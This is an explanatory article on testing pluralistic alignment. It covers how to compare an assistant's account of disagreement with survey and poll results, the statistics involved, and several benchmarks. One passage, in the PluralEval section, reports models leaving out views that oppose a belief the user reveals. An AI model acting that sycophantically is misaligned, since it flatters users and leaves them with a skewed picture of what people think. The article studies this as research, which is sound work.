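# Testing whether AI answers reflect the spread of opinion in small expert fields

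## What a pluralistic answer is and what it is tested against

Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI research that studies how a language model should answer when people disagree. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. One common way to test for pluralism is to compare a model's answers with the results of an opinion poll. The same comparison works for experts in principle. If 40% of the researchers in a field accept some claim, an assistant that describes the field should put support for it near 40%. But many expert fields are small, and a survey of one may bring in only a few dozen replies, which makes its results an unreliable standard to test against.

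In an invented example, about 150 people in the world research a method for detecting lies told by AI systems. A colleague sends round the statement "Within ten years this method will work reliably" with a five-point scale, and 20 of them answer. Two strongly disagree (10%), four disagree (20%), three neither agree nor disagree (15%), eight agree (40%) and three strongly agree (15%).

A journalist now puts the same question to an assistant, which might reply in any of these ways:

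- **A verdict.** The method will probably work.
- **A list.** Some researchers are confident, some expect it to work but see obstacles, some are undecided, some doubt it and some think it a dead end. The assistant gives the main reasons for each position and no numbers.
- **A list with percentages.** The same positions and reasons, with an estimate that 5% of researchers strongly disagree, 15% disagree, 20% are undecided, 45% agree and 15% strongly agree.

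### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines terms that later benchmarks have adopted. It calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would accept it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

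A response has Overton pluralism if it sets out the whole window of reasonable answers. A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as members of that population are. A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer from a point of view it is told to take. For example, when told to answer as a utilitarian, or as a researcher who distrusts the method, it gives an answer that follows from that point of view.

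The verdict fails the Overton definition, but we can't tell from a single reply whether it fails the distributional one. Suppose the journalist asks the question a hundred times in fresh conversations. If the model answers "agree" 40 times, "disagree" 20 times, and the other options in the panel's proportions too, it has distributional pluralism, even though each reply is one-sided. If it answers "agree" every time, it lacks distributional pluralism.

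The list meets the Overton definition if it omits no reasonable position. It cannot meet the distributional definition, because it gives no frequencies and asking again produces the same list. The list with percentages can meet both if percentages stated in the text count. Under Sorensen and colleagues' strict definition they do not, because it defines distributional pluralism by how often a model gives each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) does count them. It measures a model's distribution in three ways: from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, from a string of 30 sampled answers, and from the percentages the model states when asked (its verbalised distribution). Counting stated percentages seems right for an assistant, since a reader sees only one answer.

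The method used to get a distribution from a model matters a good deal. Meister and colleagues told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a toss. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were well off the stated bias, while the percentages they wrote and the 30-toss strings they produced came much closer.

The journalist's three replies provide no evidence about steerable pluralism. Testing it requires both a prompt that specifies a condition and independent evidence of what people who fit that condition believe.

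### Why passing one test does not mean passing another

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found that language models often acknowledged values on both sides of a clinical dilemma and then recommended the same thing nearly every time. They gave 50 dilemmas, each with two medically defensible recommendations, to 25 physicians and 12 models, and each model answered each dilemma ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. The researchers measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and one when two options split evenly. Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, while the physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to an 18–7 split. The models' answers also did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians most. The instructions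 forced a choice, so the result concerns verdicts, and a model free to lay out both options might have done so well.

In an older study, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Overton pluralism went up after training and distributional pluralism went down. On short questions about controversial topics, the raw model mostly argued yes or no and its answers varied between samples, while the assistant version mostly presented both sides and its samples resembled one another. The size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, because the model was small and is now several generations old, and because GPT-4 sorted the answers into yes, no and both. The mechanism is plausible, though, since a model that gives everyone the same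 balanced summary can't reproduce the variation of opinion in a population.

A benchmark therefore needs a separate score for each kind of pluralism. *VITAL* (2025), a set of health questions, measures steerable pluralism by accuracy and distributional pluralism by a distance between distributions, and assesses Overton pluralism separately.

A difficulty specific to Overton pluralism is deciding which views belong on the list. Two of the 20 researchers strongly disagree, and whether they are a "significant part" of the field depends on the threshold. A threshold of 5% would include the dead-end view, but one of 15% would exclude it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) compares this to how Wikipedia's editors decide which positions are fringe, and notes that the problem is harder for an AI system because it must respond to arbitrary questions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic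 Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose scoring both coverage, the share of human-supported views that appear in the answer, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people support. Without the validity score, a model could do well by listing everything. A list with all five positions plus one that nobody holds would have full coverage but a validity of five-sixths.

A list that is too inclusive produces false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes this fault as presenting both sides of a matter of verifiable fact when one side is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model might state the support or certainty behind each answer, as the list with percentages does. That list includes the two dissenters without implying that they make up half the field.

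### Measuring the gap

How close is the third reply to the panel? Write *p* for the panel's shares and *q* for the assistant's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*| = ½ (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.10

The figure means that two of the 20 panel members, a tenth of the panel, would have to change their answers for the two distributions to be equal.

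Squared distance instead adds up the squared differences, which here gives 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. Squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution diverges from the average of the two, which here is *m* = (0.075, 0.175, 0.175, 0.425, 0.15). Each divergence is calculated with the Kullback-Leibler formula, Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*), where *p* is the panel's or the assistant's distribution. With logarithms to base 2, the panel's divergence from the average is 0.0117 and the assistant's is 0.0130. Their mean is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.012, on a scale from zero to one. Using the average keeps the result finite, whereas a direct Kullback-Leibler comparison of the panel with the assistant is infinite if the assistant gives 0% to an option that somebody on the panel chose.

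Published figures are not always comparable. The same 0.012 would be 0.009 with natural logarithms, and some papers report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.11. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which quantity and logarithm base they used.

Here are the three measures for the third reply and for some other distributions an assistant might produce, each against the same panel:

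| Assistant's distribution | Total variation | Squared distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree" every time | 0.60 | 0.455 | 0.396 |
| 20% for each option | 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| The stated percentages (5, 15, 20, 45, 15) | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Strong dissent left out (0, 30, 15, 40, 15) | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.057 |

The "agree" verdict matches the panel's most common answer but still does far worse than an even split, which reflects no knowledge of the field. So a model can correctly identify the most common view among experts and still be far from the spread of their views.

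The last two rows have the same total variation distance, but one of them gives no weight to a view held by two in 20 researchers. That row's Jensen-Shannon divergence is more than four times as large as the other's. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a three-option example and recommend checking separately for answers that have dropped to zero.

All three measures ignore the order of the scale, so moving a researcher from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as moving her to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance, which Sorensen and colleagues list among the options, measures how far opinions must move along the scale to make the two distributions match.

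### The field, the sampling frame and the panel

The 20 replies used so far come from only part of the field, which is the 150 people doing the research. The sampling frame is the list of people the survey's organiser asked for answers. Suppose she compiled it from the author lists of two workshops and got 120 names. The panel is the 20 who answered. Another 100 were asked but did not reply, and the remaining 30 researchers, perhaps students or company staff who do not publish, were never asked. When a test puts a model 0.10 away from "expert opinion", that figure is the model's distance from the panel, not from the whole field.

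The boundary of the field is a choice. Including people who build on the method without studying it might double the number of people counted and change the shares. The overall shares may also conceal camps within the field. In an extreme case given by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option, and a model swaps the two figures. The model's overall distribution matches perfectly, but its distribution for each group is at a total variation distance of 0.6 from the real one.

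A gap of 0.10 may therefore be the model's error, or it may have come from the survey, in one of three ways.

Chance is one reason a panel's shares can differ from the field's. A different 20 of the 150 experts would have given somewhat different counts, and each person on a panel of 20 accounts for five percentage points. Even a model that reported the field's exact shares would usually miss the panel's by some amount, which is called the panel's noise floor.

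Nonresponse bias can also skew the panel. If enthusiasts answer surveys about their own method more readily than doubters do, the panel will lean towards "agree" however many people the organiser invites.

The way the question was asked could also have affected the survey result. A theorist and an engineer may interpret "work reliably" differently, and a scale without a midpoint would have forced the three undecided researchers to pick a side. The order of the options and the date of the survey can also matter. The model's answers can shift too, depending on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

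### Opinion and truth

The main objection to this kind of test is that an answer can match expert opinion and still be wrong. The two dissenters may have the better argument, and a model that detected this would not help its readers by obscuring it with a 40% share for "agree". *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* makes a similar argument against the idea of an assistant that never persuades anybody, because such an assistant would have to hide the facts most likely to change a person's mind.

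The test concerns how a model reports disagreement. "About 40% of these researchers agree" is a factual claim about people, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the method ever works. Even insiders can get such claims wrong. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) surveyed professional philosophers and found that, as a whole, they had quite inaccurate beliefs about how views were distributed in their own profession. If members of a field misjudge its divisions, an outsider who relies on an assistant is unlikely to notice when the assistant misjudges them too.

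This defence works better for stated percentages than for verdicts. A model that answers "disagree" to a random one in five journalists may closely match the panel over many conversations, yet leave each journalist misinformed about the field. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for models that simulate or stand in for a population, such as to pilot a survey. They grant that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

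An assistant can report the split and then argue for a side. Wu and Bodhwani separate describing what people believe from deciding how to act on it, and the test compares only the description with the panel. A model can side with the two dissenters and give its reasons without hurting its score, as long as it still puts strong disagreement at about 10%. If it exaggerates that share to make its own position look more respectable, its distance from the panel increases.

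## Benchmarks built on opinion polls with thousands of respondents

The first tests of distributional pluralism took their reference distributions from national opinion polls. Because thousands of people answered each question, researchers could treat the human distribution as nearly exact and focus on the model's. They found that the method used to get a distribution from a model can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

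### Two datasets from 2023

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The questions cover topics from guns to personal relationships. For each one, the researchers worked out how the American public and each of 60 demographic groups answered.

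A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Santurkar and colleagues showed each model a question with lettered options, recorded the probabilities of the letters and rescaled them to add up to one. They compared the result with the public's answers using the Wasserstein distance, since most questions had ordered options. On most topics, the nine models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to make the match worse, and one OpenAI model put Joe Biden's approval rating above 99%.

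Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, again using token probabilities, and found its answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also put far too much probability on single answers. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. When told to answer as a Russian would, it gave a probability of 74% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold.

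Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use both sets of questions. Later work also suggests that some of the concentration came from reading answers from token probabilities.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

The biased-coin test showed that token probabilities can be far off even when the prompt contains the right answer. Meister and colleagues then ran all three of their methods on real opinions, using five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA. They also made a new dataset by asking 346 crowd workers how likely they were to read books from a list of 235 that the New York Times had picked as the best of the past two decades.

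Each model had to match a particular group, such as Democrats or the people of one country. In one version of the prompt, the model had only the group's name. In the other, called few-shot steering, it also had five similar questions with the group's real answers to them. The score is the average total variation distance from the group's answers, so lower is better:

| Model | Token probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
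|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | not available | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | not available | 0.309 | 0.254 |

An even split across the options, which uses no information about the groups, would have scored 0.363. GPT-4's stated percentages did much better than that, while its token probabilities did much worse because they were concentrated on one or two answer letters.

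Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how even a model's probabilities are, can flatten them afterwards. This brought GPT-4 down to 0.273 but barely helped Llama. However, Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that best fit the human answers. Doing the same in a test against 20 experts would use the experts' answers to improve the model's score, which defeats the purpose of the test.

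The models also did better at stating a distribution than at producing answers in the right proportions. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and measure it as the percentage by which the error of the 30-answer string exceeds the error of the stated percentages. For GPT-4, the errors were 0.278 and 0.229, a gap of about 21%. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Opus.

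Not all of that gap has to be the model's fault. If you draw only 30 answers, the shares will be somewhat off even if you draw from exactly the right distribution. Meister and colleagues did this with the real human distributions and got an average total variation distance of 0.115, which they call the discretisation error. For *n* independent draws, its expected size is approximately

½ Σ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / π*n*)

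where *p* is the true share of each option. Take the invented panel of 20 lie-detection researchers, with shares of 10%, 20%, 15%, 40% and 15%. A model that drew answers in exactly these proportions would still miss by about 0.14 on average with 30 draws. It would take 120 draws to halve that. The discretisation error doesn't simply add to a model's other errors, because the two partly cancel. It might explain a fair part of GPT-4's gap, but probably not much of the gap for Opus.

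The 0.229 figure can be put in context with human guesses, because Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for the American polls and the books. The workers' average error was 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same material. The workers are a low standard, since nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about each other. Those who belonged to the group they were estimating, such as Democrats estimating Democrats or men estimating men, had no statistically significant advantage over outsiders. That fits with Bourget and Chalmers's survey, in which philosophers misjudged the views of their own profession.

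Every model except GPT-3.5 did better when given real answers to similar questions. Models given only the group's name tended to rely on stereotypes. For example, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with the true figure of 12%.

### When a model's percentages and its own answer disagree

Stated percentages may not predict which answer a model picks when it has to choose one, even though they seem to be the best method. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this in *Speak vs. Know* by giving World Values Survey questions to three open models, each told to answer as a typical person from one of 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage was not the one whose letter had the highest token probability. For example, a model might state that most Mongolians agree with a claim, then disagree with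 it when asked to answer as a Mongolian.

The stated percentages were closer than the token probabilities to the real distributions, but no better at identifying a country's most common answer. They were closer because their spread was more like that of human answers. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, where one means an even split. The stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were much less even, at 0.17 to 0.51.

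A model that spreads percentages evenly can match a group's opinions without having any information about that group. When one of the models, OLMo, stated percentages without being given a country, its answers were second closest to Mongolia's out of the 66 countries, level with those of the United States and other Western countries. OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians were split almost evenly on many questions, so a nearly flat distribution was close to their answers. The same could easily happen with experts, who often divide evenly on open questions. A tester should therefore check whether the model matches the experts' answers better than an even split would, and include some questions on which the experts mostly agree.

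Liu and colleagues' remedy is to mix the two distributions. Averaged over six models and three datasets, the mixture agreed with the model's own most likely letter 96% of the time, up from 72% for the stated percentages, but its distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. That trade-off may be reasonable for simulating survey respondents. It has little appeal for testing how an assistant describes a field, because the journalist never sees the letter the model would have picked.

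### Base models and assistants

Whether to ask for percentages or individual answers also depends on whether the model is a base model or has been post-trained as an assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew poll to compare three open models before and after post-training. The comparison covered the American public as a whole and six groups within it.

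In the emulation task, the model played a survey participant and answered in its own words, without seeing the answer options. It did this 100 times per question, and a second language model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. In the estimation task, the model saw the options and stated the percentages directly.

Post-training made all three models worse at emulation. For the largest, Olmo 32B, total variation distance rose from 0.274 to 0.427. Two of the three models improved at estimation, including Olmo 32B, whose distance fell from 0.223 to 0.185. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers could test only on estimation, did best on that task, with a distance of 0.142. The decline in emulation performance fits what Lake and colleagues saw in Llama 2.

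The base models weren't especially good emulators, though. An even split across the options would have scored 0.271, about the same as the base version of Olmo 32B. The base models looked better on Wasserstein distance, so their mistakes tended to be on neighbouring options. They also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

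These results have three limitations. The model that sorted the replies agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of a sample of 200, so some of the emulation error may come from the sorting. Companies don't release the base versions of their most capable models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for them. The poll dates from 2019, but the models learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025, and opinion may have changed in between. This gap could be a much bigger problem in a young research field, where a few years can change what the experts are arguing about.

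Pew also publishes its results, so a model that estimates them well might be reproducing them from its training data. A good score on Pew's questions may therefore not carry over to a field whose opinions nobody has written down. An unpublished survey of 20 researchers doesn't have this problem, which is one advantage of small panels.

### Prompts, decoding and the number of samples

Seemingly minor settings can reverse a test's result, even after the tester has chosen a method. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models. He varied whether the model reasoned before giving a number, and also the decoding, which is how the model picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling picks tokens at random,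 favoring the more probable ones.

For each question, Libovický took the squared difference between the model's average answer and a country's, with answers scaled from zero to one. For comparison, Britain and the United States were 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran were 0.069 apart. When the Mistral model reasoned first and sampled its answers, it was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as one Western country is to another. With the same prompt and greedy decoding, it was 0.188 away, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran.

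Mistral is the extreme case. With the same kind of prompt, EuroLLM's two figures differed little, at 0.125 and 0.130. A tester who tried only one setting couldn't tell whether her model behaved like Mistral or like EuroLLM.

Libovický needed about 100 samples from a model for a stable average and several hundred for a stable Kullback-Leibler divergence, while many earlier studies had used between one and ten. Extra samples are easy to collect, but they reduce only the noise in the model's answers, not the uncertainty that comes from surveying only 20 experts.

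Libovický also checked how answers to different questions go together, which question-by-question scores miss. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, treating each conversation with a model as one respondent, and compared the pattern with that of each country. Distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while distances between a model and a country ranged from 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral setting that had come so close to the American averages scored 1.62, and its simulated respondents' opinions were much more strongly correlated than real people's.

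Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a related problem in newer models. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked for either one answer or a set of percentages. On American social attitudes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' answers and the public's was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with percentages. Asking for percentages therefore still seems to work better in newer models, and the results match the public's overall shares very well.

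The same models greatly exaggerated how much a person's identity determines their views. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but as much as 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A model that correctly reports the overall split in a research field might still exaggerate how far theorists and engineers disagree.

### What polls provide and a small field lacks

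National polls typically aim for a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The pollster can then estimate how much chance is likely to have affected the result. The organiser of the lie-detection survey could have picked names at random, but she had no way to ensure that the people she picked would answer.

Many people also ignore pollsters, who partly correct for this with demographic weights. If women are half the population but only 40% of the respondents, each woman's answer counts as 1.25 answers and each man's as 0.83. Weighting may make little difference in a good national sample. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the human distributions with the official weights, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the unweighted ones was at most 0.0003. A panel of volunteers could be much less representative of its field, but weighting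 it requires knowing the field's makeup, and there is no census of lie-detection researchers. Even with a census, weighting 20 people is risky. If 30% of the field works at companies but only two of the 20 respondents do, each of those two people would account for 15% of the weighted result instead of 5%.

Polls also have many respondents per group. The World Values Survey had between 1,200 and 3,036 respondents in each of the six countries Libovický used. Meister and colleagues' set of books is the exception in this literature, with only about 18 ratings per group for each book. By the formula above, even a model that stated a group's true shares would be expected to differ from 18 people's ratings by roughly 0.15. Without steering, GPT-4's stated percentages differed from the book ratings by 0.230 and from the OpinionQA answers by 0.400. Meister and colleagues concluded that models are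 harder to steer on books than on politics, which may be true, but steering also had much less room to help on books.

Finally, polls have standard questions. Pew's specialists word theirs so that respondents will understand them in the same way. Even these questions don't transfer perfectly to models. Durmus and colleagues warn that a question designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Libovický changed "your life" to "human life" to make models less likely to refuse, so models and people answered slightly different questions.

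In a small field, the survey organiser often writes the questions and sends them out without testing them first. If panel members interpret "work reliably" differently, an assistant could pick one meaning, report the field's view of it perfectly, and still give an answer that differs greatly from the panel's.

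## Benchmarks that ask whether a view appears in the answer

A test of distributional pluralism needs the share of people who hold each view, and 20 replies give only a rough estimate of those shares. Overton pluralism looks easier to test with a small panel, because the tester needs only a list of the views people hold and a way to check which of them appear in the answer. The coverage score is the fraction of the listed views that the answer includes. But a list drawn from 20 people may miss some of the field's views.

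### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced OvertonBench in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. It measures coverage by asking people whether a model's answer represents their own view. They recruited 1,208 Americans whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity and political party resembled the country's. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political disputes such as gun control, and 45 were about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Eight models, all now well out of date, answered every question.

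Each participant dealt with three questions, which works out at about 60 people per question. For each one, a participant:

1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. rated how well each model's answer represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully);
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering algorithm then used the votes to put people who had voted alike into the same group, and each group stands for one viewpoint. The algorithm doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran it with many settings and kept the version that separated the groups best, which gave an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, or "mostly represented". The score for one question is

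coverage = (groups with an average rating of at least 4) ÷ (all groups)

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size.

Suppose the 20 lie-detection researchers rate the assistant's list of positions, and their votes sort them into the same five groups as the survey scale did:

| Group | Ratings | Average | Covered? |
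|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 3, 4 | 3.50 | No |
| Disagree | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Undecided | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | Yes |
| Agree | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.50 | Yes |
| Strongly agree | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | No |

Three of the five groups are covered, so coverage is 0.60. Those three groups contain 15 of the 20 researchers, so weighted coverage is 0.75. The list mentions all five positions, but the people at the two extremes don't think it represents them well enough.

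In the study, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to just over 0.41 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

These scores may understate how many views the answers mentioned. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six groups, even though the group that wanted stricter laws had about 61% of the participants. It seems unlikely that seven models discussed gun control without mentioning the case for stricter laws. Perhaps participants gave middling ratings when only part of an answer presented their side. Another reason models often missed the largest group, Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, is that people who share a viewpoint don't all agree on whether an answer represents it.

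The models' ranking also depended on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the other questions, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others. A good score on public controversies is therefore weak evidence about how well a model covers the views in a research field.

Because human ratings are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried an automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It predicted how each participant would rate an answer from the participant's written statement and ratings of other models' answers to the same question. The researchers tested it on the 15 political questions by replacing one model's human ratings at a time with predictions. The rank correlation between the resulting scores and the human ones averaged 0.88, where 1 means an identical order.

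That figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because the other seven models kept their human ratings each time. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and the participants ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge also needs human ratings as input, so it couldn't replace experts, though it might be useful for testing a new model on questions they have already worked through.

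### Checking an answer against separate claims

OvertonBench puts each person in one group per question, but experts often hold combinations of views. A researcher might accept that a lie-detection method works on today's models, doubt that it will work on later ones, and think the usual benchmark is flawed. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) handles such combinations better because its PluralEval framework uses the claim, not the person, as the unit of analysis.

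One benchmark uses about 1,200 discussion threads from Reddit on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method splits each comment into separate claims, groups the claims that express the same opinion, and summarises each group as one viewpoint, so one commenter can contribute to several viewpoints. The model under test receives the original question and must give a number of possible opinions in a single response. A second model then checks which of these opinions match viewpoints from the threads.

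This gives two scores. Recall is the share of the crowd's viewpoints that appear in the response, the same idea as coverage. Precision is the share of the response's opinions that match something the crowd said, much like Wu and Bodhwani's validity score.

The main finding is that coverage falls when the user reveals a belief. The models tended to leave out views that opposed the user's, a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one check on the personal conflicts, Mundada and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt contained a belief. A journalist who mentions that she thinks lie detection is overhyped may therefore get a narrower account of the field than one who asks neutrally, so tests should include both kinds of prompt.

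The matching step is a weak point. Two annotators checked 100 of the second model's decisions, which matched theirs 80% of the time. Most of the errors counted related but subtly different opinions as the same. Mundada and colleagues argue that this affects all models equally, so comparisons between them still hold. But it would still inflate the coverage scores, and experts in a field may disagree over just such subtle differences.

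A peer reviewer also objected that nobody had shown that people find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a rater would need to know all the crowd's viewpoints to judge this, which is hard to arrange. It may be easier with experts, who have usually heard most of the positions in their field.

### Arguments by invited writers

Of these benchmarks, *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an exchange between experts. It uses forums from the *Boston Review*, an American magazine, which commissions replies to a lead essay in each forum. The dataset contains 448 replies from 61 forums, about seven per forum, with a median length of 1,150 words. It also includes 1,039 shorter essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times*. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote essays on the same questions.

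To compare the human and model essays, Kim and colleagues used a language model judge to extract each essay's main argument and rate how much every pair of arguments in a debate overlapped. They counted two arguments as the same if the judge rated them equivalent or strongly overlapping. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge's decisions matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time. Recovery is the share of the distinct human arguments in a debate that at least one model essay also makes.

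Given only the question, the models mostly repeated one another. In samples of up to five *Boston Review* essays, 78.6% of the human arguments matched no other in the sample, compared with 18.4% of the models' arguments. This isn't a test of Overton pluralism, since each essay argues for one position. A second prompt, for a set of essays in a single response with arguments as varied as possible, comes closer. With that prompt, the five models together still recovered only 63.1% of the human arguments in the *Boston Review*.

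The models missed rarer arguments more often. In the *New York Times* debates, the models together recovered 98.1% of the arguments made by several writers, but only 67.8% of those made by a single writer.

The models may have read many of these debates in training, so Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on the six newest forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. In these forums, 84.0% of the human writers' arguments matched no other, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments. When asked for variety, the models recovered 53.8% of the human arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model known to have a training cutoff before all six forums were published. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, only one forum was clearly published after the cutoff, and the makers of the other two models don't disclose their cutoffs.

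Recovery was about nine points lower on these six forums than on all 61, which might mean that the models had memorised some of the older forums. But the six probably contain only about 44 replies, so chance could easily produce a gap that large. It is safer to conclude that memorisation doesn't explain why the models' arguments are so alike, since having read a debate should, if anything, have helped a model reproduce its range.

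Magazine editors probably choose contributors who will say different things, so the replies may be more varied than those of seven experts chosen at random. That makes the forums a demanding test, but a poor guide to which views are common in a field.

### Views that a small panel misses

As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a benchmark can measure coverage only against the views that its data collection makes observable. For a random panel, the chance of missing a view is easy to calculate. If a share *s* of the field holds it, each respondent has a probability of 1 − *s* of not holding it, so the probability that nobody among *n* respondents does is

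(1 − *s*)ⁿ

For a view held by 5% of the field and a panel of 20, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table gives the same probability for other views and for panels about as large as a *Boston Review* forum (7) and the group that handled each OvertonBench question (60):

| Share of the field holding the view | 7 people | 20 people | 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| 5% | 70% | 36% | 5% |
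| 10% | 48% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 21% | 1% | Almost zero |

A panel needs 59 respondents to have a 95% chance of including a given view held by 5% of the field. The formula slightly overstates the chance of missing a view in very small fields, because it assumes the same person could be picked twice. In a field of 150, a random panel of 20 would miss a view held by eight people 31% of the time, compared with 33% by the formula.

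The chance of missing at least one view is much higher. If the lie-detection researchers held seven views about the method's main obstacle, with shares of 35%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%, fewer than one in four random panels of 20 would represent all seven. On average, a panel would miss 1.2 of them.

Measuring coverage against a panel makes a model look better than it is when the panel lacks some of the same views the model leaves out. An answer that names only the four most common of seven views has a true coverage of 4/7, or 0.57. Measured against panels of 20, its coverage would average about 0.68. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is usual, since models most often fail to produce rare arguments.

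The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates the share of the field whose views nobody on the panel expressed. It equals the number of views that exactly one respondent expressed, divided by the number of respondents.

Suppose the 20 researchers describe the main obstacle in their own words, and their answers fall into six groups of 7, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If you set aside each respondent in turn, two of the 20 have a view that none of the other 19 expressed. The next person asked should have about the same chance of bringing up a new view, so the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. In the imagined field, the true figure is 5%, because the panel missed one of the smallest views.

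Kim and colleagues' measure of how many arguments match no other can be read the same way. In samples of five, the figure was 78.6%, so a fifth writer had roughly a four-in-five chance of making an argument that none of the first four had made. Seven replies probably fall far short of covering all the arguments such writers could offer.

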